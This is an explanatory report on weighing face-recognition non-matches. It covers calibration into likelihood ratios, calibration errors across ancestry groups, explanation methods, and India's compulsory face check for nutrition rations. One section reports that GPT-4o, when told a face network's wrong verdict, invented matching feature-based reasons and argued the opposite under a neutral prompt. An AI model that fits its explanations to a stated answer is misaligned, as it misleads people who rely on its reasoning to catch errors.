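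The ratio of 1/20 is an average over every pair below the threshold, from near misses to pairs with no resemblance. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) uses a blood sugar test for diabetes to show how such an average can mislead. A result below 98 mg/dL counts as negative and has a likelihood ratio of 0.42, which is evidence against diabetes. But a result between 93 and 98 mg/dL, which also counts as negative, has a ratio of 1.17, which slightly favours diabetes.

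Face scores can behave the same way. Suppose strangers' scores follow the bell curve used earlier, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.07, and the threshold is again 0.28. Suppose same-person scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives an FNMR of 4.8%. The likelihood ratio for a score is the height of the same-person curve at that score divided by the height of the strangers' curve. The last column starts from even prior odds and also includes the examiner's "same", which has a likelihood ratio of 18.

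| What the officer knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "same person" after the examiner's "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-match, score hidden | 1/21 | 46% |
| Score 0.27 | 177 | more than 99.9% |
| Score 0.20 | 2.5 | 98% |
| Score 0.10 | 1/47 | 28% |
| Score 0.00 | 1/1,100 | 2% |

The screen shows all of these results as "non-match". Yet a score of 0.27 is strong evidence for "same person", since only about 6 in 100,000 pairs of strangers would score that high. The examiner and the network hardly disagree about such a pair. At a score of 0.00 they disagree sharply, and the examiner's opinion is not enough to outweigh the score.

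Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, so an agency can't copy these numbers. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh note that the ratio for an exact value is hard to derive without a large database. It is hardest to derive near the threshold, where same-person and different-person pairs are both rare.

### Turning scores into likelihood ratios

A similarity score has no forensic meaning on its own, according to Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026), in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*. Laboratories convert it into a likelihood ratio through calibration, which uses scores from pairs known to show one person and pairs known to show two. A common method, logistic regression, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the ratio:

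$$\ln LR = \alpha + \beta s$$

Here *s* is the score, and the software fits α and β to the known pairs. If α is −8 and β is 40, a score of 0.20 gives a ratio of 1, 0.25 gives e² (about 7.4), and 0.10 gives e⁻⁴ (about 1/55).

The calibration fit must give same-person and different-person pairs equal total weight, as *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) explains for a similar problem with texts. Suppose a passport office calibrates on its own files, which contain 99 genuine pairs for every impostor, without correcting for the imbalance. The output will already include prior odds of 99 to 1, so an officer who then multiplies it by 99 counts the rarity of impostors twice.

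The calibration pairs should also resemble the disputed pair. In *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues (2024) tried calibrating on pairs with the same image quality and visible attributes, such as glasses or head angle, as the pair under test. For the passport applicant, the office would need pairs of adult photographs taken about two decades apart. The researchers also found that sharpening faces with CodeFormer, an image-restoration program, made the results less reliable, so an officer should not use it on the old photograph.

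The same kind of regression can combine several sources. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013) describes software that learns a weight for each system's score and can include quality measures for both samples being compared. In principle, an examiner's rating could be another input. Unlike simple averaging, regression weights each judge based on past results and produces a likelihood ratio that the officer can combine with prior odds.

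Laboratories check calibration with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

$$C_{llr} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{mean}_{\text{same}} \log_2\!\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{LR}\right) + \text{mean}_{\text{different}} \log_2(1 + LR)\right]$$

A perfect system scores 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1 scores 1. The measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. A same-person pair adds only 0.07 to the measure's average if its ratio is 20, but 4.39 if its ratio is 1/20.

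Even a well-calibrated score omits how common the observed features are, which an examiner may notice. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, calls this typicality and distinguishes it from similarity. Photos of two people with ordinary faces might get the same score as two photos showing the same rare scar, although the shared scar is better evidence. A model of the features themselves could account for this, but such models are hard to build. Vergeer's best model, which was for glass fragments, still performed worse than a leading existing system, with a Cllr about 1.5 times as high.

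The same score can also correspond to different probabilities of a match for different faces. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, found that ordinary calibration of FaceNet scores on a standard benchmark overestimated the probability of a match for Asian faces and underestimated it for white faces. They made the calibration also depend on the position of the two embeddings, so that the same score could produce different probabilities. At an FMR of one in 1,000, one version raised the share of genuine pairs that ArcFace accepted on that benchmark from 61.7% to 64.9%, but another version lowered it from 62.9% to 44.7% on a smaller benchmark.

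### Different groups under one calibration

Geradts measured how far likelihood ratios are wrong for different groups when everyone shares one calibration. Few collections contain enough people from every group in surveillance conditions, so he generated 4,991 artificial people. He balanced the set by ancestry (18 groups), gender and age, and removed people who looked too much like someone already in it. He used image-editing software to place each person in 13 everyday scenes, then degraded the pictures to resemble CCTV stills, with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide. He also simulated video from six types of camera.

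He made 689,484 comparisons between passport-style portraits and the scenes, stills and video frames. He tested eight systems, seven open-source and one a commercial product used in forensic work. With a separate threshold for each kind of picture, set at a false match rate of one in 1,000, the commercial system rejected 13.2% of genuine pairs in the edited scenes, 17.1% in the CCTV stills and 44.0% in the video. A non-match from that system therefore divided the odds that both pictures showed the same person by about 7.6, 5.8 and 2.3 respectively.

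These rates exclude images in which the software found no face. At its default setting, the commercial system found no face in 22% of all images, mostly CCTV and video images with small faces. Lowering the minimum face size reduced this to 3.3%. Without that change, the test would have left out many of the hardest images.

On passport photographs, the groups hardly differed. On CCTV and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average for people of Afro-Caribbean, South Asian or Southeast Asian ancestry, while Europeans had almost none. All the systems showed the same pattern.

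Geradts then calibrated the scores in two ways, once for everyone together and once for each group separately. Averaged over seven systems, the shared calibration made likelihood ratios about 2.1 times too high for Indonesian faces and about 2.6 times too low for Northern European faces, relative to the average group, so the extremes differed by a factor of more than five. If a disputed CCTV pair had combined odds of 0.9 under the shared calibration (a 47% probability of "same person"), correcting for the average error would give about 70% for a Northern European face and 30% for an Indonesian one.

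Neither a newer network nor accounting for image quality eliminated the differences between groups. The newest network had the lowest (best) Cllr on scenes and stills but the largest group differences on video. Including image quality in the calibration lowered one network's Cllr on video from 0.44 to 0.26 but left its group differences unchanged. A single Cllr for the whole population can hide these differences.

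The use of artificial faces could have created the pattern. The image generator made some groups too uniform, and Geradts had to remove 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. With a second generator, the differences in likelihood ratios were about half as large. He therefore checked the results on several collections of real faces.

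FairFace has 65,351 adult photographs but no identity labels, so tests on it could measure only false matches. The commercial system's false match rate on FairFace was 8.7 times as high for Indian faces, the worst-affected group, as for white faces. BFW and RFW, two collections of celebrity photographs, contain several pictures of each person, so Geradts could use them to test likelihood ratios with six open-source networks.

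| Group | Error under one calibration, BFW | Error under one calibration, RFW |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 2.4 times too high | 1.3 times too high |
| Asian | 1.4 times too high | 1.3 times too low |
| Black or African | none | 1.3 times too high |
| White | 3.5 times too low | 1.3 times too low |

The errors are again relative to the average group. In both collections, a single calibration also favours "same person" too much for Indian faces and too little for white faces, while the result for Asian faces is inconsistent. The errors are smaller on RFW, whose clearer pictures make genuine pairs easier to tell from strangers in every group. The fivefold figure is therefore a warning about poor pictures, and a laboratory can't use it as a standard correction. Geradts did not run the commercial system on BFW or RFW, so its likelihood ratios have not been checked this way.

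Calibrating each group separately would require the laboratory to know the person's group, and in this study it did not improve overall performance. Geradts also tried adjusting each score by how strongly the same picture resembled a fixed set of 600 other faces, which requires no group labels. One version, which used only the 100 most similar faces, halved the differences in likelihood ratios on artificial video. On SCface, a collection of real surveillance pictures of 130 people, that version gave 4% to 7% of different-person pairs a ratio above 1.

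A simpler version, which used all 600 faces, worked much better on SCface. It had a Cllr of 0.020 when calibrated only on artificial CCTV stills, compared with 0.018 when calibrated on SCface itself. Geradts chose this combination after comparing several, so it still needs to be tested on other surveillance pictures. SCface is also too small and too uniform to show whether the method is fair to different groups.

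The differences between groups were small on passport photographs, which is encouraging for the officer at the counter. But the artificial people barely aged between pictures, so the result may not hold for portraits taken twenty-two years apart.

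## Can an explanation of the network's output settle the disagreement?

A calibrated score shows how much weight a result deserves for a given kind of pair, but not why a particular pair scored low. If the officer could see that a shadow across the applicant's cheek had lowered the score, the non-match would be much weaker evidence. If the shape of her eyes had lowered it, the officer would have more reason to worry. Several methods are meant to show what lowered a score.

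### Why nobody can check the numbers directly

In the earlier example with three numbers per photograph, today's picture was **a** = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the old one was **c** = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their score was 0.48, all from the second entry (0.8 × 0.6). Suppose the developer rotates both arrows together, so that **a** becomes (0.96, 0.28, 0) and **c** becomes (0.36, 0.48, 0.8). The score is still 0.48, but about 0.35 of it comes from the first entry and 0.13 from the second. Rotating every embedding in the system the same way would change the lists of numbers without changing any results. This is one reason no single entry measures a feature such as the jaw.

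A colleague with the complete network and both photographs could redo all the arithmetic and confirm the 0.48 without reaching a step that deals with the eyebrow scar. The output is opaque in this sense, whereas the colleague could dispute an examiner's written reasons.

To settle the disagreement, an explanation would have to correctly identify which part of the picture affected the score. It would also have to help the officer judge whether that part is evidence about identity, and this is harder.

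### Hiding parts of the face

The simplest method is to hide part of the face and see what happens to the score. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, divide the face into as many as 30 named parts, such as the left side of the nose. They remove one part from both pictures, run the network again and calculate

$$\Delta s = S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{part removed}}$$

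Suppose the passport pair scores 0.48. Hiding the eyes lowers the score to 0.40, so the eyes were adding 0.08. Hiding the jaw raises it to 0.53, so the jaw was subtracting 0.05, and without it the pair would have passed a threshold of 0.50. Exactly the same numbers could come from one woman whose jaw has aged twenty-two years or from two women with different jaws, so the officer cannot conclude from them that ageing caused the non-match.

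The finished map reflects the network's output less directly than these numbers suggest. Doh and colleagues multiply each effect by a weight based on how much the part matters across many photographs, so with 30 parts the top one counts 30 times as much as the last. They also scale the positive and negative effects separately, so the colours don't show whether the similarities outweigh the differences. When they altered one part of a photograph, for example by pasting on a false mouth, the map sometimes marked untouched parts as dissimilar too, which they attribute to the network reacting to the face as a whole.

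In *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, Lu (2024) hides random patches instead of named parts and checks which pixels tend to be hidden when the score is higher or lower. Lu proposes that an explanation should show similar regions when the system reports a match and dissimilar regions when it reports a non-match.

Hiding part of a face image makes it unlike ordinary photographs. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) point out that black squares add sharp edges, which a network may treat as features. They add that blurring may not remove the information, because modern networks handle blur well. A change in the score can therefore come from the mask itself as well as from the loss of what it covers.

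### Working backwards from the score

A gradient measures how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Software can calculate this for all the pixels at once by working backwards through the layers. Grad-CAM, a popular method, stops at the last convolutional layer, where the picture has shrunk to a grid of perhaps seven by seven cells. It works out which cells influenced the score and enlarges the grid to cover the photograph.

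This assumes that each cell reflects the pixels underneath it. Zhang and Günther tested the assumption on three face networks of different depths. In the shallowest, the cells corresponded roughly to the areas beneath them. In the two deeper ones, cells in the top row drew on the middle of the face, so a bright patch over the applicant's forehead could be a response to her nose.

Their own method traces the score back to the pixels. It changes the picture in 500 tiny steps, each chosen to lower the score, and then maps the pixels that changed most. To explain a non-match, it takes steps that raise the score instead. In photographs of people whose scarves covered their mouths, this second map highlighted the covered area. An officer who saw such a map would know to ask for a new picture.

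When a non-match has no such obvious cause, Zhang and Günther doubt that a map of dissimilar regions always makes sense, because two strangers may differ everywhere and people can't easily say which region should stand out. They therefore show these maps for reference and analyze mainly the similar regions, which are less useful to an officer who has to explain a non-match.

### Networks built from small patches

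Instead of explaining a network afterwards, developers can build one whose score is easier to take apart. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, cut each 112-by-112-pixel face into overlapping patches. The network makes a separate list of 512 numbers for each patch without seeing the rest of the face, and the embedding is the average of these lists. If *f*ᵢ is the list for patch *i* of picture A and *g*ⱼ the list for patch *j* of picture B, the cosine similarity works out as

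$$S = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j f_i \cdot g_j}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j f_i \cdot f_j}\;\sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j g_i \cdot g_j}}$$

The denominator is the same for every patch, so the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of patches. With 33 patches of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 33 × 33 = 1,089 contributions, which add up exactly to the score.

The design did not reduce average accuracy on seven public benchmarks. With patches of 56 by 56 pixels, the best version averaged 95.7%, and with the smaller patches it averaged 95.2%. ArcFace trained on the same photographs averaged 95.1%. These figures don't measure accuracy at the strict false match rates that border agencies use.

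Even so, the contributions come from different comparisons than an examiner would make. The network compares every patch with every other, so an eye in one picture can add to the score by resembling a cheek in the other. On the two benchmarks with large age gaps, 60% to 65% of the patches in same-person pairs were most similar to a patch from a different place on the other face. The network also still turns each patch into 512 unnamed numbers, so the officer could learn that the area around the jaw contributed little, but not what difference there caused this.

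Ozturk and colleagues also tried to correct false non-matches by blurring the regions that contributed least according to the maps. Some same-person pairs then scored higher, typically when the blurred region was hair, but the overall false non-match rate stayed the same.

### Testing whether a map is right about the network

A heat map can look sensible and still misidentify which parts of the picture affected the score. Researchers check for this with two tests. In the deletion test, software removes pixels from one picture, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and recalculates the score as it goes. If the map is right, the score should drop sharply early on. The insertion test starts with an empty picture and adds the most important pixels first, so the score should rise early if the map is right.

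The area under each curve sums up the result. Suppose the score is 0.8 at the start and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 after the software has removed each further quarter of the picture. The area is about 0.28. If another map gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the area is about 0.48, so that map did worse at finding the pixels that mattered. Ozturk and colleagues report these averages for one benchmark:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
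|---|---|---|
| Random map, ArcFace | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Gradient map, ArcFace | 0.481 | 0.660 |
| Masking map, ArcFace | 0.282 | 0.787 |
| Patch network's own map (28-pixel patches) | 0.199 | 0.822 |

On insertion, the gradient map was no better than a random one. The masking map did much better but needed 2,260 runs of the network, which took about a minute per pair on an ordinary processor. The last row is for a different network from the others, so it doesn't show that the patch map would explain ArcFace best.

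All these results come from same-person pairs, and the tests measure how well a map finds what keeps a score high. A pair that the network has rejected already has a low score, so deletion can't lower it much further. The officer would need a test of whether a map finds what kept the score low.

A map can also pass both tests when the network is wrong, because the tests measure only how well the map describes the network. Ozturk and colleagues cite earlier findings that heat maps often look similar for correct and incorrect predictions. If a correct non-match and a mistaken one both produce maps centred on the eyes and nose, the maps can't help the officer tell them apart.

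### Explanations in words

A sentence such as "the jawlines differ" is easier to understand than a heat map, and the officer can check it against the photographs. *VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to compare two faces and explain its answer in sentences like this. The training required many example explanations, which a language model wrote. The language model described each face separately, then received both descriptions and the correct answer, and wrote a paragraph justifying that answer.

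The examples therefore show how to argue for a known answer. They also compare written descriptions more than faces. One example, about two pictures of the same woman, includes the statement that "the minor difference lies in the level of detail regarding facial hair", which is a difference between the descriptions. Human annotators checked the examples but evidently missed errors like this.

Hannan and colleagues scored the finished model by how closely its explanations resembled these texts, and it did better than two simpler designs. This shows that the model learned the style of the texts, but not that the features in its explanations affected its answer. Showing that would require something like the deletion test, such as covering the jaw and checking whether the answer changes.

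Doh and colleagues have a firmer basis for their explanations because they give a language model the table of measured effects to put into words. But a model can still make claims that go beyond the table. One illustrated its explanation with two photographs of someone's grandmother taken a year apart and claimed, with no measurement to support it, that the network would rate her nose as dissimilar.

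### How GPT-4o argued both ways

In an experiment by Sony and colleagues, GPT-4o followed AdaFace's wrong verdicts, which shows that a fluent explanation can be worth little. The experiment used 200 pairs of pictures, half of which AdaFace had misjudged, and three prompts. The first gave AdaFace's verdict and score and asked for the reason. The second gave only a score from "a face recognition model" and asked for the reason. The third asked whether the pictures showed the same person and did not mention a network.

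| Prompt | Right about AdaFace's false non-matches | Right about its false matches | Right about its correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and score | 10 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Score only | 38 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Neutral question | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100 of 100 |

In one of the false non-matches, GPT-4o justified the verdict by citing misaligned eyes, nose and jawline. When asked the neutral question, it described the same two photographs as consistent in eye shape, smile, facial structure and even the position of an earring, and confidently declared a match. It did the reverse with a false match. A reader who saw only one of the two explanations would probably have been satisfied with it.

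GPT-4o had no access to AdaFace's embeddings. It was given two pictures and at most a score and a verdict, so it was guessing when it wrote that AdaFace had detected misalignments. The likelihood ratio from the previous section measures how much such a guess should count as evidence. With the verdict in the prompt, GPT-4o supported all 50 correct non-matches and 40 of the 50 false ones, so its support divides the odds of "same person" by only 1.25 (1/0.8). With the score alone, it supported 12 of the 50 false non-matches, and the divisor rises to about 4. An officer who reads a convincing defence of the non-match should hardly change their mind if its author had been given the verdict.

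Disagreement is more informative. GPT-4o contradicted the stated verdict in ten of the false non-matches and in none of the correct ones. Even when it went along with a wrong verdict, it sometimes described features that pointed the other way. The officer could use such a text as a list of things to look at, and check each one in the photographs. (An earring would be a poor choice.)

Sony and colleagues counted GPT-4o's right answers but didn't test which features had produced them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reasons GPT-4o gave, even after the neutral question, were the actual basis for its answers. They also tested harder photographs, choosing 2,000 same-person pairs with low AdaFace scores and 2,000 different-person pairs with high ones. GPT-4o judged 80.7% of the same-person pairs correctly, slightly fewer than AdaFace's 84.0%. It did much better overall only because AdaFace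 misjudged all the different-person pairs. These figures count the 221 pairs GPT-4o declined to judge as errors, so it may have matched or beaten AdaFace on the same-person pairs it judged.

Combining GPT-4o's scores with AdaFace's brought no improvement on a larger, more ordinary set of pairs. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may compare faces better or be less likely to follow a stated verdict.

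### Whether explanations help people reject wrong results

No published experiment seems to have had people judge pairs of faces with and without a heat map or a worded explanation while the network was sometimes wrong. Of the 61 people Doh and colleagues surveyed, 78% preferred the maps of named parts to a traditional heat map, and about three-quarters found the explanations clear. But the participants weren't asked to catch errors, and a clear explanation of a wrong result could make that result more convincing. One participant who preferred the traditional map objected to translating the network's methods into human terms if this made the account less accurate.

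The closest evidence from face matching concerns similarity scores. Showing the score beside the network's verdict did not help people catch mistakes. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* reports that people followed the network's answer less when they had to ask for the score, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Kokje and colleagues note that a score doesn't really explain the verdict, so a better explanation might still help.

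Experiments on other tasks give little reason to think an explanation would settle the disagreement. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed the age of a face with a network's help, and neither sound nor faulty heat maps significantly changed their accuracy or their trust in the network. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) tested 165 people on a classifier's mistakes. Those who also saw similar examples as an explanation judged the mistakes to be more correct than people who saw no explanation did, whereas a reviewer needs help recognizing mistakes.

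*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles on many kinds of task. Adding an explanation to a machine's advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller. Results varied considerably, so some explanations may work well for particular tasks. The average is for overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how often people rejected wrong advice.

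### Trusting a network without understanding it

Even if explanations are this unreliable, the officer may be able to trust the network without one. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 for computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in trusting the results of an opaque computer simulation if a reliable process produced them. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the software, checks that its results hold up when conditions change, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

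The view fits how people treat one another. The officer can rely on the colleague who recognizes the applicant as her old schoolmate without asking her to explain how, so it would be odd to demand reasons from a network with a better record than most people. But the officer can ask the colleague when she last saw the applicant, and her answer may reveal a weakness that her general record would not.

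Brandon Garrett, a legal scholar, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argue that in criminal cases, someone who could lose their liberty should be able to examine and challenge the method behind the evidence, even if that method has a good record. They also argue that a government that wants to use an opaque system should have to justify it, and they reject the assumption that opaque systems are more accurate. The patch network's results support them on accuracy, at least on public benchmarks. In a 2019 paper that Ozturk and colleagues cite, Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the model itself. She recommends building interpretable models from the start.

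The passport case is difficult for both positions because nobody has tested the network on enough pairs like this one. NIST's long-gap mugshots come closest, but few if any of those pairs span the years from 19 to 41. Under Durán and Formanek's argument, the network's success on other photographs isn't enough to justify trusting the non-match. But every pair is new in some respect, so the office has to decide which differences matter. A new background probably doesn't matter, but aging beyond the tested range may. To judge this, the office needs to understand what makes networks fail, even if it can't follow the calculation in a particular case.

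An interpretable network would not remove the need for such data. If its patches show that the applicant's jaw contributed almost nothing to the score, the officer still has to know how much a jaw usually contributes when the two pictures show the same woman at 19 and at 41. Without other pairs of that kind, the officer can use the map only to see where to look. The map is most useful for faults that are obvious once seen, such as a crop centred on a poster or a scarf covering the mouth, and it could settle those disagreements in seconds.

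Garrett and Rudin's argument is also about what an institution owes the person it is judging. If an applicant says that the network got her case wrong, the passport office can't answer her by citing a low error rate. It can answer her properly without examining the network's internal workings, by checking evidence that both of them can examine, such as fingerprints or another photograph. If it refuses her on the non-match alone, it has neither a relevant record of accuracy nor a reason that she could dispute.

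## What has happened where staff could not, or would not, overrule the output?

The passport officer can ask for fingerprints or a driving licence, and can renew the passport despite the non-match. Workers in India's main nutrition programme for mothers and small children lost most of that freedom in July 2025, when the Ministry of Women and Child Development made a face match compulsory before a pregnant woman or new mother could take home food rations. Many of these workers come from the same villages as the women they have to turn away when the match fails.

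### How a mother collects her rations

The programme runs through about 1.4 million local centres called anganwadis. Twice a month, a woman can collect a packet of food there, such as a wheat mix with ghee and dried fruit, for herself or for a child under three. The worker records each packet in the Poshan Tracker, a government phone app launched in 2021.

Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, describes the steps a worker follows before giving a woman food. The worker first confirms the woman's identity through Aadhaar, India's national system of 12-digit identity numbers. This step, called e-KYC, requires a one-time code sent to the phone number on the woman's Aadhaar record. The worker then points her own phone at the woman, and the app prompts the woman to keep her face straight and blink. If the app matches her face to a stored photograph,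 the worker can hand over the food.

For children up to age six, the app checks a parent's or guardian's face because the Aadhaar records of children under five contain no biometric data, according to a parliamentary reply reported by LatestLY, an Indian news site. If a mother's face fails to match, her child can therefore lose food too.

Accounts differ on how often a woman has to complete these checks. The ministry told Parliament that the code and the Aadhaar face match are needed only once. A Delhi worker quoted in Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women's nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* said she had to repeat the code and the photograph at every distribution. The ministry and the worker may be describing different versions of the app, or two separate comparisons, one with the Aadhaar photograph at registration and another with a stored picture at each collection.

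The ministry has not disclosed which network compares the faces. Anoop, a researcher at Aalto University in Finland who examined the app for Rizwan, found parts of Google's ML Kit in it. ML Kit finds a face in a picture, like the detector in the passport system, and Google says it "does not have facial recognition capabilities". Other software must compare the faces, so this evidence does not establish Rizwan's statement that a Google algorithm decides who eats.

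Without knowing which network is used or its threshold, nobody outside the government can work out its false non-match rate for pregnant women, or how much a non-match should count. Rizwan reports that the ministry has not said whether anyone tested the system on pregnant women before introducing it. The stored photographs can also be old. One 26-year-old mother's Aadhaar photograph was taken when she was 18.

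### When the worker knows who the woman is

Until the end of June 2025, workers could press "skip" when the app asked for a face match. Down To Earth reports that a new version removed the button, and that workers across the country received messages on 30 June telling them to reinstall the app. In *When A Face Scan Decides Who Eats And Who Keeps Their Job* (Rizwan, 2025), a Delhi worker called Shalu said workers used to be able to verify women by hand, but now "there's no room for flexibility".

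After a woman gave birth, Shalu needed to change her record from "pregnant" to "lactating". The woman had dark spots on her face and looked tired, and the app did not match her. Shalu went to her home three times after work, but the match failed each time. In the end Shalu gave her the food and made a manual entry, "hoping my supervisor understands".

The app evidently still accepted some kind of manual record, but Shalu couldn't count on her superiors to accept it. She had good grounds for overriding the result, because she knew where the woman lived and that the woman had just had a baby, and the network could use neither fact.

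Suppose a worker in her position is 99.99% sure who the woman is, which is odds of 9,999 to 1. A non-match from the median algorithm in NIST's tests, on mugshots taken at least twelve years apart, would divide those odds by about 164, leaving them at about 61 to 1. Refusing the woman would make sense only if giving a packet of food to the wrong person were at least 61 times as harmful as withholding one from a new mother.

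A worker could lose much more than the price of a packet. Shalu said supervisors question workers whose records fall short, and that repeated shortfalls could put their jobs at risk. Delhi's workers had reason to take this seriously, because more than 800 of them had allegedly lost their jobs for protesting in 2022, and about 145 were still waiting to return despite a court order. AR Sindhu, general secretary of a national federation of anganwadi workers, told Down To Earth that officials were threatening workers with dismissal if the face match failed "for any reason". She said the ministry had warned state governments that failure to comply would affect revisions to the programme's funding rates.

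Most workers therefore try to get the app to accept the face. At a centre in Karpi, a village in Bihar, a worker called Neelam asks women to take off their headscarves, remove their lipstick, wipe away sweat and stand nearer the doorway. In Delhi, a woman who was eight months pregnant had come for the third day running. Her stored photograph showed her with a blue scarf over her head, so the worker suggested covering her head again. The app accepted her after several more attempts.

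One match at Neelam's centre took nearly ten minutes, and the checks take more than four hours a day in the weeks she has to do them. "We are just taking blind shots," she told Rizwan. Another worker, in Jharkhand, spends almost 1,000 rupees of a 10,500-rupee monthly wage taking women to an office 12 kilometres away, where the phone signal is strong enough for verification.

Some workers still feed people whom the system has dropped. Shyamla Devi, who has worked at a centre in Jharkhand since 2007, was told to remove at least four children after their mothers repeatedly failed the check. The children still come for lessons and morning snacks, and she feeds them from whatever the centre has. But a supervisor's message warned workers that future quantities of food would depend on the number of people authenticated by face. If officials enforce that rule, food for the removed children will have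 to come from the other children's share.

### Failed matches, missing codes and missing food

Reports about the face check often mix together the different reasons a woman may leave an anganwadi without food. The clearest case of a face mismatch in Rizwan's investigation is Preeti's. In November 2025 she was nine months pregnant and anaemic, and had gone without rations for four months because the app couldn't match her to an Aadhaar photograph taken before her marriage. She twice travelled four kilometres to have the photograph replaced, and both times officials told her the server was down. She expected the problem to return after the birth, when her face would change again.

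The app did not match the face of Renu, the 26-year-old with the photograph from age 18. A better face-matching network would have solved that, but she also couldn't receive the code, because her Aadhaar record was linked to a phone that her husband had with him on a building site in Delhi.

| What fails | Reported example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Face match | Preeti's photograph from before her marriage | A person with authority to confirm who she is, or a newer photograph |
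| One-time code | Renu's husband has the phone in Delhi | Another way to complete e-KYC |
| Connection or server | Women who travel 12 km for a phone signal | Checks that work offline |
| Food supply | Centres in Jharkhand with nothing to hand out | Food |

Codes and connections seem to cause much of the trouble. The Delhi worker quoted by Down To Earth said that 25 people in her area had such problems, including lost phones and numbers that no longer worked, and that she had sent their names to her superiors. Della Lena and Crispino interviewed seven anganwadi staff in a tribal district of Andhra Pradesh for *In Andhra's tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers' burdens*. The staff described poor connections, limited access to phones, little experience with digital tools and faults in the apps.

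When Rizwan reported on centres in Jharkhand, many had received no supplies for two months. Women still had to come and have their faces scanned, and those who passed every check could leave with nothing. Workers said the system removed women who stayed away too long, although the programme's rules don't explicitly require regular scans.

No published count separates these causes. The interviews establish that face mismatches have kept some women from food they were entitled to, but they can't show how many people went without rations for this reason.

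### What the official percentages count

The most alarming national figure comes from the end of 2025, when government data seemed to show that almost half of those eligible had received no rations through the face check. The percentages in the press do not match the counts printed beside them, so the table recalculates them, with Indian units converted to millions.

| Date | Eligible | What the count covers | Number | Reported share | Share from the counts |
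|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | 49.1 million | Completed e-KYC and face capture | 36.9 million | 75.12% | 75.2% |
| December 2025 | 47.3 million | Completed the initial paperwork | 45.1 million | 91.38% | 95.3% |
| December 2025 | 47.3 million | Received rations through the face check | 27.9 million | 52.68% | 59.0% |
| June 2026 | 43.7 million | Completed e-KYC and face matching | all but 932,322 | 97.87% | 97.9% |

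The August and June figures agree apart from rounding. For December, both Rizwan and Madhukalya, who reported the same data for the *Deccan Herald*, give percentages that are too low for their counts. Rizwan's percentage would be correct only if 49.4 million people were eligible, and Madhukalya's only if 53.0 million were, so no single corrected total explains both. Madhukalya also describes the figures as covering children, while Rizwan applies them to everyone in the scheme.

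If the counts are right, about 19.4 million people, or 41%, had not received rations through the face check by the end of December. The data don't show that these people were "locked out", as Rizwan describes them. Some may have had no food to collect or may not have come, and others may have received food without a face match, as the woman Shalu visited did.

The latest figures look much better. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that the ministry told Parliament 97.87% of active eligible people had completed e-KYC and face matching by June 2026, and Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir* gives the same national figure. Two opposition members of parliament had asked how many people had their food delayed or denied because of failures in the app, the face check or the codes, but the ministry did not give that number.

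The 97.87% figure is not a substitute for it. If the Aadhaar face match is needed only once, as the ministry says, the figure probably counts people who have matched at least once. It could therefore include a woman who matched in 2025 and has failed at every collection since. And some of the 932,322 people without a match may have received food another way.

Another official figure doesn't show how many women failed to get their packets either. The Press Information Bureau's *Poshan Tracker* (2026), a government factsheet, states that more than 55 million people received supplementary nutrition on at least 15 days in May 2026. That total covers the whole nutrition programme, including cooked meals provided at the centres.

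Results also vary too much between states for faces to be the main explanation. In June, only 1,504 of Karnataka's 2.3 million eligible people (0.06%) had not completed the checks, compared with 9% in Kerala and 25% in Arunachal Pradesh. More likely causes are differences in phone coverage, in how officials run the scheme, or in how readily they remove people who fail.

### Removals from the rolls

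Removing people whose faces fail to match raises the matching rate. Suppose a centre has 50 women on its list and the app matches 46 of them, a rate of 92%. If the worker deletes the other four, the rate rises to 100%, although the app still matches only the same 46 women. If she then adds four new women whose faces do match, the list returns to 50 and its length no longer shows that anyone was removed.

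Workers told Rizwan that supervisors often instructed them to remove at least three or four women per centre who kept failing the face match and to replace them with others. The supervisors wanted the government's dashboard to show "100% FRS completion" (FRS is the facial recognition system). At Neelam's centre, three pregnant women and five nursing mothers had lost their places because their faces no longer matched old photographs.

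Rizwan calculates that more than a million women would be affected if one centre in ten had similar failures. The arithmetic is correct (140,000 centres with eight women each makes 1.12 million), but the one-in-ten rate is an assumption. Rizwan's interviews with more than 15 workers in three states show how removals happen, but there were too few to show how common removals are.

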